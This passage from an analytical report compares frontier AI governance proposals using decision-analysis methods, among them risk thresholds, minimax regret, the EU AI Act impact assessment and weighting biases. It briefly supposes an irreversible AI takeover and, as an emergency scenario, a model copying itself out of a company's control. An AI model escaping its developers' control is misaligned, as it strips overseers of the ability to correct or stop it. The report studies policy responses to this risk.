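Limits on AI can apply to a system's capabilities or to the risk it creates. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes limits on risk as more principled but harder to apply. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wants a limit on risk for fairly advanced systems. Before release, national authorities would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm was below authorised levels, which somebody would still have to choose.

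*How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, proposes, as one of four options, requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1 per cent a month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk in advance, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether a company had complied.

The group offers its figures as an example and says it is highly uncertain about them. It supposes that moving from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything would take eighteen months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It then supposes that regulation could cut that chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for eighteen months, the chance that at least one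 would cause a takeover would be about 42 per cent. A monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk, so if slower development stretched the period to thirty months and the companies still ran the full 1 per cent each month, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

The AI Futures Project admits that its 1 per cent limit is enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. The group chose its much higher figure by asking what the United States could achieve alone without losing its lead. It has therefore already traded safety against competition with China, and a legislator who adopted the limit would also adopt that trade. The group also warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

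Experts seem to agree more about who should set limits than about what the limits should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the views of 166 experts in 2024, who generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

With more than one limit, it may be that no option meets them all. If the legislator requires 40 points of risk reduction, at most three months of delay and an openness score of at least 6, all four options fail and she has to relax at least one limit. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the same problem for a regulator who promises both a monthly risk ceiling of about 1 per cent and no more than twelve months of delay. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

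In Gan's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, which makes roughly seventeen months in total. The regulator has thirty months at most: eighteen for development at full speed and twelve of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay. Even above that level, meeting both may be impossible because the company also needs computing power to develop the model.

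### Choosing without a forecast

Nobody knows how productive safety research will be or how fast AI will advance. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* concerns cases like these, where regulators can describe the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight. Policy analysts often speak of *deep uncertainty* when the people involved can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which model of the problem to use.

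*Robust decision making* is a method for such cases. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organisation, where they had been working separately on policy problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies. They look for actions that would do reasonably well whatever happens. In outline, the procedure that Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes works like this:

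1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options and the main things they don't know.
2. A computer model estimates how each option would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. The analyst looks for the futures in which an option does badly and works out what they have in common.
4. The group changes the option to protect against those futures, and the analyst tests it again.

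The analyst might find that L does badly mainly when AI advances slowly, because it then delays harmless systems. The legislator could then add a clause that suspends licensing until models reach a certain capability level. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, calls this process "deliberation with analysis", so the process has much in common with the third view.

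If the legislator still wants a single answer, she can add a rule such as *minimax regret*. The regret of an option in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The overall values below are invented:

| Option | Value if AI advances slowly | Value if it advances fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
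|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

C wins, although it isn't the best option in either future. D is best if AI advances slowly but very poor if it doesn't, and L has the opposite problem.

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, which is an advantage only if the legislator really has none. C has the highest average value when the chance of fast progress is between about 22 and 57 per cent. If she thinks fast progress is more likely than that, she has a good reason to choose L, which minimax regret leaves out. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost everyone agrees on dropping dominated options, but that ways of choosing among the remaining options are at most "reasonable".

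The list of futures matters too. Add a third in which AI advances explosively and L, C and D are worth 90, 50 and 10. C's largest regret rises to 40 while L's stays at 30, so L wins. (Regret also depends on which options are in the table, even those that nobody chooses, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes.)

A bigger limitation here is that each overall value already combines risk, delay and openness, so somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts before calculating any regret. The analyst could calculate regret separately for each criterion, but the three results would again have no common unit. Minimax regret therefore helps with uncertainty about the future but doesn't resolve the conflict between criteria.

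Climate researchers have used the rule on a large scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 differently built models and finds that robustness favours faster emissions cuts.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) formally applies this approach to AI, though to a narrower question than choosing between bills. Gan asks how a regulator should make a company divide its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers thirteen possibilities and looks for the fixed division with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with what an informed regulator could achieve.

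In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the extra chance is at most 0.15 percentage points under the main limit on what customers may lose. In the other three it can reach 5.9 points. Gan warns that a robust choice isn't necessarily low-risk. In the main scenario, the best fixed division reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 per cent to between 55 and 58 per cent, depending on how much computing power customers can use once development ends.

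Other writers on AI use this kind of reasoning without the calculation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and keep its later options open. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies lack robust decision making. It proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans in advance for specific emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. None of this work has yet stress-tested L, C and D, or the real proposals they resemble.

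### Comparing what the proposals assume

A legislator can also put off the ranking and ask what each proposal needs in order to work. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, did this for five American proposals at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The proposals date from 2023 and 2024:

- OpenAI's account of how it manages frontier risk
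- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups
- a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI
- SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed
- a framework from four US senators

They asked three questions of each proposal. Which risks matter, and who should have primary oversight? Who has to carry out the tasks, and can they? Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims? They used the answers to compile a list of assumptions, some of which appear below.

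| Assumption | Proposals that make it |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose information about how they develop AI | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
| Government should do most of the oversight | 4 |
| Outside auditors exist and can do the work | 4 |
| Government has enough technical talent | 4 |
| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |

The proposals agree much less about techniques. Only two or three assume that watermarks, preventing the theft of models or tracing harms back to AI will work. Similar fears can also lead to different remedies. The scholars' proposal and SB 1047 both responded to fears of catastrophe, but only the scholars' proposal called for licences. Only SB 1047 assumed that developers can completely shut down a model. OpenAI's was the only proposal that left most oversight to industry, and the company has since asked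 Congress to require federal testing.

Narayanan and colleagues don't judge which proposal is best. They also warn that leaving an assumption out of a proposal doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it, so the counts show only what the writers chose to discuss. They advise starting with the assumptions that several proposals share. Money for auditors or incident-reporting channels would be useful under most of these plans, so a legislator can vote for it before choosing between L, C and D.

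She should check the shared assumptions first, because a false one could weaken the case for several proposals at once. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found that auditors lacked independence and that the scope of audit standards was poorly defined. If that is still true, C and D would both reduce risk by less than the matrix shows. L would then look better by comparison, unless the licensing agency relied on the same auditors.

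## How AI governance proposals have been compared so far

Most studies that apply MCDA to AI help an organisation choose between AI systems. The few that compare policies measure quite different things. European officials rated several possible laws against a list of objectives before they proposed the EU's AI Act. More recently, researchers have used language models to search for good policy packages and to score what a law's text emphasises.

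### Choosing a design for the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, called it the world's first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI. Officials had first compared five possible laws with a baseline in which the EU passed no general law on AI. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists them:

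- **Option 1**: a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
- **Option 2**: separate rules for particular sectors or problems
- **Option 3**: mandatory requirements for high-risk AI
- **Option 3+**: the same as Option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- **Option 4**: mandatory requirements for all AI

The officials used four criteria. The first was effectiveness, which they divided into four objectives. The others were efficiency (the ratio of costs to benefits), coherence with other EU policies, and proportionality (a law should go no further than it needs to). They marked each option from 0 (no better than the baseline) to +++ (much better). In a note, they told readers to read the table only vertically, presumably so that readers would compare the options on one criterion at a time instead of adding up the plus signs.

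In words, the officials' verdicts were roughly as follows:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 3+ | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | Same as baseline | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Legal certainty | Same as baseline | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Enforcement | Same as baseline | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
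| Single market | Partly better | Partly better | Better | Much better | Better |
| Cost-effective? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherent? | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Proportionate? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission chose Option 3+ without giving weights to the criteria. For most of the comparison it didn't need them, because Option 3+ dominates Options 1, 2 and 3 on these verdicts. That dominance is partly due to the coarse scale, which gives a voluntary label the same verdict on proportionality as a mandatory law, even though the label puts no burden on a company that doesn't want it.

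Option 4 is the only serious rival to Option 3+. It does better on safety and rights and on enforcement, but worse on the single market, cost and proportionality. The officials had to decide whether the extra protection was worth the extra burden, and they thought it wasn't, because most of the additional systems would pose little risk. That argument is reasonable, but it is also the reason for all three of Option 3+'s advantages, including the single market, where Option 4 lost ground because higher costs might mean fewer AI products.

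This repetition could change the result under ELECTRE I, which needs only the order of the verdicts. Suppose all seven rows have equal weight, the concordance threshold is 0.6, and there are no vetoes. Option 3+ is at least as good as Option 4 on five of the seven rows (0.71), so it outranks Option 4. Option 4 is at least as good on only four (0.57), so it doesn't outrank Option 3+. If cost-effectiveness and proportionality are merged into one row, each option is at least as good as the other on four of the six rows (0.67), so they outrank each other and the method ranks neither above the other.

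The European Commission reported that industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the mandatory requirements to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object, so some of those it consulted would probably have chosen differently. The table can't show whose priorities led to the choice, because the officials never wrote down how much extra protection would justify the extra cost.

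### What the reviewers said

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews impact assessments before a proposal goes ahead. The board rejected the first draft of this assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised version the following March (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021).

The board's main complaint about the first draft was that the options differed in legal form but their content was unclear. It wanted reasons for banning four particular practices and for the list of high-risk systems, as well as alternatives to both. This criticism is important because the burden of Option 3 depends heavily on which systems the law counts as high-risk. A law that counts 5 per cent of AI systems as high-risk would impose a very different burden from one that counts half of them, but both would appear in the table as Option 3.

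The board also worried about cost. Even in March it complained that the officials had not clearly justified their figures or given sources, which made it hard to tell whether small companies could afford to comply. According to the executive summary, compliance would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI. Checking compliance could add another 2 to 5 per cent.

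The officials had no comparable figures for the benefits. In the draft that the board reviewed, they described every benefit as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable", and said it was impossible to calculate the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. They may well have been right, but it means that when they called Option 3+ cost-effective and Option 4 not, they were comparing a sum of money with a written description, as American officials had to do under President Clinton's order.

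The AI Act became law in 2024 and kept the basic design of Option 3+. It bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems and encourages voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Lawmakers also added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which none of the five options had singled out. Most of the American proposals concern these models, so the 2021 comparison is little help in choosing between a licensing agency and a disclosure law. The Act is also not much use for testing the cost forecast, because its requirements for high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

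The Commission tried a more formal multi-criteria analysis for its 2022 proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Reviewers objected that two of the options were too similar for their different scores to be credible. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

### Searching for a package of policies

The Commission compared five ready-made options, but a legislature can usually combine measures in many ways. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for good combinations of measures against three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested actions against each harm, such as making news publishers disclose any use of AI. They suggested 31 actions against political manipulation alone. A package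 can include or leave out each one, so there are 2³¹, or just over two billion, possible packages.

The researchers scored a package with this formula:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, and D is public support. The Greek letters are the weights. Each part has its own method of measurement:

- *Harm reduction (M).* A language model rewrites three short stories about the harm, set in the United States around 2029, as if the package had become law. The model then rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, on scales from 1 to 5. M is the average improvement over the original stories, with 65 per cent of the weight on severity.
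- *Cost (C).* The four researchers rated the cost of each action from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and C is the sum for the package. Any one of them could also declare an action nonviable for legal or technical reasons.
- *Public support (D).* Members of the public rated how much they agreed with each action, from 1 to 7, and how high a priority it was, from 1 to 3. The researchers multiplied the two averages. D is the average of these products across the package.

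The researchers then rescaled the components by how much they varied across 1,000 random packages. They couldn't score two billion packages, so they used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on evolution. For political manipulation, it began with about 200 random packages, combined parts of the better ones, made a few random changes and repeated this until it stopped finding improvements. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best package, and repeated searches often ended with different packages that had similar scores.

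The results depended heavily on the weights. The table gives averages for the three harms:

| Weights on harm reduction, cost and public support | Typical number of actions | Range | Drop in severity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1–2 | 1.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 7–15 | 1.76 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 3–8 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 2–4 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 3–13 | 1.73 |
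| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1–2 | 1.19 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1–2 | 1.42 |

With equal weights, the search chose only one or two actions. For political manipulation, the only action it chose was for technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data. With all the weight on harm reduction, it chose between 7 and 15 actions, some of them nonviable. One package against sensationalism had 12 actions, including four that the researchers had ruled out, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts.

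### What the formula rewards

The formula favours small packages because it averages public support across the actions in a package. For political manipulation, openness about data has the highest public support score, 19.74, followed by openness about AI in news stories with 18.90. Combining them lowers the average to 19.32, although people strongly support both, and also raises the cost. Adding an action to the most popular one can therefore improve the score only through the harm term. A high score for a package of one or two policies, with harm, cost and public support weighted equally, is therefore weak evidence that so few are enough.

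Barnett and colleagues used the average so that a package wouldn't gain support just by including everything. That is sensible, but a sum would also have been defensible and would have favoured larger packages. Specifying "equal weights" therefore doesn't settle how much each concern counts.

The length of the list also seems to affect how many actions are selected. When the researchers combined the three harms and searched through 62 actions, equal weights led to a selection of about eight actions instead of one or two. Rescaling may be part of the reason. Random packages from a longer list vary more in total cost, so the same extra cost becomes smaller relative to that variation.

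Another problem is that the cost ratings cover only the burden on whoever carries out the action. Having news publishers check all their stories gets the maximum cost of 3, but having the government require publishers and technology companies to check facts gets a 1. This is presumably because the government only has to write the rule. The companies would still have to pay for the checking, so a legislator who used these ratings would underestimate the cost of her mandates.

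The nonviable actions show the value of combining weights with limits. The researchers removed these actions from the search whenever cost had any weight. When cost had no weight, about two-thirds of the searches selected at least one of them. The researchers take this as evidence that expert judgement is important, and they recommend excluding such actions whatever the weights, which amounts to a limit of the kind described in the fourth view.

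A weighted sum can also exclude compromises. Suppose that, on scales where higher is better, one package scores 1 on harm reduction and 0 on cost, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. None of them dominates another, but the third can never win. For any two weights that add up to 1, its weighted score is 0.45, while at least one of the other two scores 0.5 or more. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss trade-offs like this. They preferred it to listing all the undominated packages because it makes users state their priorities before they see the results.

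### Does the language model measure harm?

The least certain part of the formula is M. People disagreed a great deal about how harmful the stories were. In the first set of ratings, six or seven people rated each of 234 stories, and the average reliability between raters was only 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Agreement among the four researchers on cost was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.481. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.)

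The researchers then asked 109 more people to rate 18 stories about the three harms. Each person rated six, so each story had about 36 ratings. The language model's ratings correlated fairly well with the average human ratings, at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. This is consistent with the low agreement between individuals, because an average over many people can be stable even when they disagree widely. The model's ratings therefore approximate an average view that few of those individuals may hold.

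More importantly, M measures how harmful a story seems, not what a law would do, as the researchers acknowledge. In the table, packages of one or two actions reduce severity by 1.28 points with equal weights, while packages of about eleven reduce it by only 1.76. Perhaps the first action accounts for most of the reduction, or perhaps the model writes a less alarming story whenever someone tells it that a law has passed. The researchers could check by asking for a rewrite after an irrelevant law, such as one that changes the colour of newspaper mastheads, but they don't report such a test.

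The researchers checked whether the choice of model mattered, because OpenAI's o3-mini had both rewritten and rated the stories and might have been too generous to its own writing. Two of Anthropic's Claude models gave lower ratings, but the gap between their ratings of the original and rewritten stories didn't differ significantly from o3-mini's. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one model, though all the models could share mistaken ideas about how laws work.

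Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to find policies worth studying further. A search for one harm and one set of weights took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, which is cheap compared with a field trial. A rough measure may be good enough for choosing what to study, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting a policy, since nobody knows how often the model's story resembles what would happen.

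### Scoring what a law emphasises

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, present a tool that measures how much a policy's text has to do with five goals, or "attributes": safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The tool does not predict the policy's effects. The researchers chose these five attributes from a list of ten to keep the project manageable, leaving out responsible and ethical AI, labour, copyright, international collaboration and elections.

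Each attribute has a rubric with weights. For safety and security, the weights are:

- 25 per cent for testing and evaluation
- 15 per cent each for incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight
- 10 per cent each for whistleblower protection, outside audits and protection from physical or personal harm

The researchers interviewed 24 experts about the attributes and rubrics. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the researchers asked them whether the individual lines and their order made sense. They adjusted the weights using these comments and an analysis of what existing policies emphasise. They say openly that the result is a judgement, and have published the code so that others can change it.

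To score a text, the tool divides it into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool compares these with the lists for the 31 lines in the rubrics and keeps the closest match for each line. The researchers tried this on 91 policies that they and the experts considered good examples of the five attributes. Of these, 73 scored highest on the attribute they had been chosen to represent, which is encouraging, although the same 91 policies had helped to shape the rubrics.

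They also ran the tool on 883 other documents from American governments. It assigned roughly the same numbers of documents to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy as two commercial language models did, but it divided the rest differently between safety and national security. The rubrics for those two attributes overlap a lot, since both cover cybersecurity.

### Emphasis is not effect

Carvão and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't mean a policy is good or would work. It doesn't even mean the policy supports the thing in question, because the tool can't tell whether a passage promotes, restricts or exempts something. A bill that exempted AI companies from outside audits could score well on audits. The AI Act scores 52.89 on national security, although it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. (The score may reflect what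 the Act says about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.)

The illustrative matrix shows how far a proposal's emphasis can differ from its effect. Suppose an analyst scores the licensing agency (L) and the disclosure law (D) from 0 to 100 on each line of the safety rubric. L requires testing and lets the agency block releases, so it gets 100 on testing and 0 on everything else, for a weighted total of 25. D gets 100 on both incident reporting and outside audits, which also comes to 25, and its total would rise to 35 if its sponsors added a clause to protect whistleblowers. Yet in the matrix L reduces risk by 80 points and D by 30. The rubric has no line for the power to block a release, and it rewards a bill for covering more topics. One of the experts similarly worried that the real rubrics might encourage too much intervention.

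The researchers also asked six commercial language models to apply the same rubrics. The models tended to give the most obvious theme a high score and the rest low scores. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking both gave antitrust 100, while Gemini gave industrial policy 2.5 and Grok gave it 0. The researchers' own tool gave antitrust 50.31 and industrial policy 39.24. They conclude that commercial models miss a law's secondary aims and that their tool describes the law more fully.

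The evidence for this is weak. Their tool gave the AI provisions of the American defence bill 49.29 for antitrust, only about one point less than it gave the Digital Markets Act. One commercial model, DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking, gave the defence provisions 0 for antitrust, which seems closer to the truth. The researchers acknowledge that methods like theirs can squeeze scores into a narrow range. If that happened here, middling scores on every attribute may come from the tool and not be evidence that a law has many aims.

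The comparison may also have been uneven. The prompt for the commercial models held at most 35,000 characters of a law, or around 6,000 words. The Digital Markets Act is several times longer, so the prompt may have left out many of its secondary provisions. Nobody had experts score the same texts by hand, which would have shown which set of scores was more accurate.

The tool could still save a legislative aide a lot of reading. It can find the passages on audits in several long bills, and policy analysts asked the researchers for a feature like that. But filling in the risk column of a performance matrix requires forecasting what each bill would achieve. Several of the experts pointed out that a bill's effects also depend on funding and enforcement, which its text may hardly mention.

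### What nobody has tested

None of these attempts compared the main proposals for frontier AI. The earlier study of five American proposals didn't rank them, and the expert survey on thresholds had no question about which plan was best. A legislator who wanted real scores for the illustrative matrix would have to produce almost all of them herself.

Nobody has checked whether a weighted sum, an outranking method, a deliberating committee and a set of limits lead to the same choice when applied to the same scores for real AI proposals. This would take fairly little work. Barnett and colleagues already have ratings of cost and public support for dozens of actions, and they suggest that citizens' juries could supply the public's views. The same jury could score the packages, then discuss them and vote, and the researchers could see how often the results differed.

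It is also unclear whether these methods change anyone's mind. Barnett and colleagues tested theirs without policymakers. Carvão and colleagues asked experts whether they could imagine using the tool, but did not show that it improved a decision. The Commission made a real decision, but it had already suggested binding requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary labels for the rest in its 2020 White Paper. Option 3+ is very similar, so the comparison may have mainly confirmed what officials already preferred.

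The Commission promised to evaluate the AI Act five years after it became applicable. The evaluation could show whether the officials were right about the costs of the option they chose. It will be much harder to find out whether they were right to reject Option 4, because no one will have tried it.

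## Do the weights measure anything?

Many of the earlier comparisons' findings depended on the weights. Changing the weights could expand a typical package of AI policies from one action to eleven. But experts who saw the weights in another team's rubrics found the numbers too abstract to criticise.

Decision analysts think a weight can measure something real about a person, namely the trade-off she would accept if she understood the options. Sceptics think the questioning produces the weight. On their view, a legislator would give different answers if the analyst listed the criteria differently or started from another number, and nothing about her would show which answers were right.

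The dispute matters for the three bills because their order is so easy to change:

| Weights on risk reduction, delay and openness | L | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | C |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.67 | D |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | L |

The first row uses the legislator's own weights, which rank the certification scheme (C) first. Moving a tenth of the total weight from delay to risk reduction puts the licensing agency (L) first instead. Someone who declines to choose and weights all the criteria equally gets the disclosure law (D).

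### Trying every set of weights

An analyst who distrusts the weights can use *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) to estimate how often each option would win under different weights. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, totals each option's score under each set and counts each option's wins. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) applies SMAA to the Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries by AI capacity, because countries that do badly may well dispute the index's fixed weights.

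If every set of weights is equally likely, D wins about 71 per cent of the time, L 23 per cent and C 6 per cent. The weights with which C wins average about 0.47 for risk reduction, 0.45 for delay and 0.08 for openness. So C mainly suits someone who cares about delay almost as much as risk and hardly at all about openness.

D looks like the safe choice in these figures because they treat all weights as equally likely, which is itself a judgement, and not a very plausible one. It implies a roughly one in four chance that catastrophic risk deserves less than 13 per cent of the weight. If the legislator says only that risk reduction should have the largest weight of the three, L wins under about 70 per cent of the remaining sets of weights and D under about 20 per cent.

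The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the criteria. Suppose she splits openness into two criteria, one for test results and one for incident reports, and gives each bill its old openness score on both. L's share drops from 23 per cent to 12, although the bills haven't changed. A legislator can use SMAA to see which priorities favour which bill, but she still needs priorities of her own.

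### Important over what range?

The most common mistake in setting weights is to ask how important each criterion is without saying how far apart the options are on that criterion. In a weighted sum, the weights multiply the scores, so their effect depends on the scale of the scores. Steele and colleagues (2009) warned in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* that if the weights stay fixed, the ranking depends on which scoring scales the analyst picks.

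Suppose the legislator rates the importance of risk reduction at 0.5, delay at 0.3 and openness at 0.2, without being told what range each scale covers. Three analysts set the scales differently. The first runs each scale from the worst bill to the best, as before. The second and third both score risk reduction from 0 to 100 and openness from 0 to 10, but the second runs the delay scale from no delay to a year, and the third runs it from no delay to six months.

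| Scales | L | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst bill to best bill on each criterion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | C |
| Full scales, with delay from 0 to 12 months | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | L |
| Full scales, with delay from 0 to 6 months | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 | D |

All three analysts used her weights and the same facts, and each would recommend a different bill.

Swing weights are meant to prevent this, since the question names the worst and best scores. They work only if people pay attention to the range between those scores. If the value function is a straight line, halving a criterion's range should halve its weight relative to the others. Researchers measure this adjustment with an index that is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all.

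In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the attribute ranges and used two methods to get people's weights. With both methods, people adjusted their weights too little. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009), Monat gives their average index as 0.34 and lists several other studies in which people adjusted their weights weakly or not at all.

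The type of question makes a large difference, though. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that used three kinds of question. According to Monat's review, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people traded one criterion against another.

Even a partial failure to adjust could matter for the bills. Suppose L's sponsors shorten its delay from six months to three and a half. The delays now range over two and a half months instead of five, so the swing on delay should drop from 60 to 30, while risk reduction stays at 100 and openness at 40. L then wins with 0.59, against 0.44 for C and 0.41 for D. But if the legislator keeps her old weights, L gets no credit for the improvement. Its total stays at 0.50 because it is still the slowest bill.

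Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, raised the possibility that people ignore the range because they already have a plausible one in mind. Monat describes six later experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this idea. In five of them, the range made no difference to the weights. In the sixth, which used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that nobody could connect with past experience, people adjusted their weights substantially. So a person may give a weight that is sensible for the range they remember, and the analyst may then apply it to a different range.

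Monat's remedy is to score options on the range people remember. He had 42 students and staff at an American university compare three cars, and asked each person to name an excellent price and a terrible one. He scored the cars between those limits and multiplied the scores by plain importance ratings. One car was $100 cheaper than another but slightly worse on fuel economy and style. Swing weights put the cheaper car ahead of the other for six of the 42 people, and Monat's method did so for none.

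He counts those six results as errors, but someone could reasonably prefer to save $100, and he had no independent measure of what the six wanted. The remedy also makes the result depend on where the limits are set. The "terrible" prices people named ran from $22,000 to $60,000. In the table above, changing the worst delay from a year to six months changed the winner from L to D, and few legislators have much experience of what a terrible delay would be.

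### Longer lists and even splits

Dividing a criterion into parts tends to raise its weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives divided into more criteria. This happened with several weighting methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options.

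Even a small effect of this kind could change the result for the bills. If listing openness as two criteria raised its swing from 40 to 47, D would overtake C. An advocate of disclosure could therefore help D a little by asking for a more detailed list.

Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) told local residents and students to avoid the bias when weighting the criteria for regulating a real lake and river system. The bias still appeared, according to *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, a review by Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018). Another experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing a criterion can lower its weight as well as raise it. It suggests that people's weights mostly reflect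 how they rank the criteria, and only partly how strongly they feel about each.

People may also start from an even split and not move far enough from it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) built a model on this assumption and tried using it to correct weights given by staff at a utility. *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) counts equal weighting among the biases that are hard to correct.

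The evidence for this bias is weaker than it first appears. If three people each put 80 per cent on a different criterion (risk, delay or openness) and split the rest evenly between the other two, the average weights are equal even though nobody wanted them to be. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, pointed out that averages over large groups drift towards even weights, so they can't show that individuals are biased.

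Marttunen and colleagues also looked for these effects outside the laboratory, in 61 real environmental and energy cases, and found no evidence of a tendency towards equal weights. The structure of the list did seem to matter. When people first weight broad headings and then divide each heading's weight among its parts, a criterion that shares its heading with few others tends to get more weight. But the cases differed in many other ways, and comparing them can't show how the same people would have weighted the criteria in a different list.

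### Where the question starts

Trade-off questions respond best to range, but they have their own weakness. In these questions, a person improves one criterion from its worst level until the gain is worth as much as moving another from its worst level to its best. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested the questions on 336 people choosing an apartment on three criteria. The researchers suspected that people stop too soon because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point.

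The legislator might be asked how far risk reduction would have to rise from 30 points to be worth as much as cutting the delay from six months to one. To be consistent with her earlier answers, she should say 60 points. If she says 55, a month is worth 5 points instead of 6, and L wins instead of C.

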